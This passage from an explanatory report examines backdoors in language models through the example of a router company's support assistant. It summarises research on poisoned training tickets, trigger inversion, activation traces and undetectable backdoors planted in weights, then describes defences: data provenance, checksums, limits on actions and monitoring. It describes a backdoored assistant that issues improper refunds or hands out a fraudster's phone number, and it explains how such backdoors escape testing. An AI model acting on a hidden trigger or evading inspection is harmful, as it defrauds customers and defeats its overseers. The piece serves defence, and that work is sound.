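The company therefore has to rerun all its tests after every update to the weights, including a new adapter or a round of training on its own tickets. Before accepting a supplier's model, it can also fine-tune a copy and test that. It should fine-tune the copy with its own tickets and training settings, because the GSM8K results show that a different update could leave the problem dormant.

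### How far the limits reach

These bounds describe worst cases. Srivastava acknowledges that they do not imply typical models have hidden triggers of this kind, and an attacker may not be able to plant the worst possible trigger.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only poison the labels of training data cannot plant a cryptographic trigger. The model learns the trigger rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many such examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. Any rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker's model to learn.

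To test this, Kaneko trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum left a remainder of at least 512 after division by 1,024. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Neither did better than guessing on the hard rule, although the attacker's models were right on 82% to 87% of the lists they had trained on.

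A contractor who can only write tickets therefore cannot give the router assistant a trigger that is cryptographically hard to reconstruct. But the argument assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, and the company has none before an attack. Kaneko calls this lack of examples the only remaining barrier. In one experiment, the trigger-inversion method PICCOLO supplied usable examples for triggers that required up to eight separate strings, but mostly failed at ten. PICCOLO was given the attacker's reply and searched for inputs that produced it, whereas a real tester would first have to guess the reply.

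Another reason poisoned backdoors are often easier to find than the worst case is that many respond to part of the trigger or to similar text, as Lelle and Microsoft's researchers found. An adaptive tester can use each partial success to decide where to look next.

Fine-tuning can also leave traces inside a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 fine-tuned models with their base models on the first five tokens of random web text. The average difference in internal activity often pointed to the subject of the training. An AI agent given this information identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and did over 30 times better on specific details. But adding unrelated text to the training data mostly removed the traces, so 25 poisoned tickets among 20,000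 ordinary ones might leave very little to find.

The evidence is less reassuring when the attacker controls the weights. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, hid backdoors in image classifiers by adding a faint pattern to the weights and covering it with random noise. They prove that distinguishing the result from a classifier with only the noise is at least as hard as Sparse PCA, a statistical problem that researchers believe is infeasible at these settings. Three existing detectors did only slightly better than guessing. The attack reduced ordinary accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a company with the original file could see that somebody had changed the weights, though not why.

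*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) constructs backdoors for networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix. Even with unlimited computing power, a tester could barely distinguish these networks from ones without a backdoor. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, which gives an attacker less control than choosing the output would.

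Neither experiment involved a language model. Bogdanov and colleagues describe earlier theoretical work that covers language models, but it relies on a way of disguising programs that is far too inefficient to use. Kaneko cites a more direct method by Draguns and colleagues, which writes cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The router company therefore has a fair chance of catching a poisoned ticket through testing and inspection, but a determined supplier of the base model could defeat both.

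### Measures that complement testing

The company can reduce the remaining risk with measures that do not depend on guessing the right question.

| Measure | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control over where data and weights come from | Poisoned tickets, altered adapters, planted documents | A dishonest supplier; honest mistakes |
| Inspection of weights and internal activity | Backdoors that leave traces, even if the trigger is unknown | Backdoors built to leave none; poisoned documents |
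| Limits on what the assistant may do | Costly actions, whatever caused them | Bad advice that leads to no blocked action |
| Monitoring in use | Failures on real inputs, including kinds missing from the tests | Harm done before anyone notices |

To control its data, the company first needs a record of who wrote each ticket and document. If one contractor wrote all the tickets that mention a blue heron invoice, the company can remove those tickets before training. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) proposes counting words in the fine-tuning data to identify trigger tokens. Word counts are better suited to finding a rare phrase than a trigger based on length or style.

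The company can check a weights file by comparing its checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, with the one the publisher lists. A match shows that nobody changed the file after the publisher calculated the code, but the publisher may have planted the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest requiring mathematical proof that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, because one of their backdoors changes only those numbers. Producing the proof would take considerably more computation than the training, and the method does not suit a customer who relies on the supplier to design the training.

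Limits on actions work even when nobody knows the cause of a failure. The router company can let the assistant request a refund but have ordinary software check the purchase date and router type before paying. The same check would stop an improper refund whether it resulted from a backdoor, a false page in the wiki or a mistake about refurbished routers. It would not stop the assistant from promising the money, so the company might also block replies that promise a refund until the software has approved it. It could also allow replies to include only telephone numbers from an approved list, to protect customers from a fraudster's number.

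Monitoring after release has an advantage over any test before release, because attackers have to use the real trigger. A random sample may still miss it. If an attacker sends 50 triggered messages in a month and staff read a random 1% of all replies, the staff have a 39% chance of seeing a reply to at least one of them. Software that checks every reply for refund promises would be much more likely to catch one.

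A monitor could instead examine incoming messages and flag those that would activate a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves that an efficient defence of this kind exists whenever the functions involved are efficiently learnable. Kaneko notes that the paper also shows, under cryptographic assumptions, that no such defence exists for general programs, so the company should check replies as well as messages.

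Once the company confirms an incident, it can switch back to an earlier version of the assistant if that version does not have the same backdoor. It can also search its logs for similar messages, which would give it the labelled examples it lacked before release. If the backdoor came from poisoned tickets, the company could reconstruct the rule behind the trigger from enough of these examples. If it came from a signature checker in the weights, the examples would not help anyone produce or predict the next trigger, and the company would have to replace the model.
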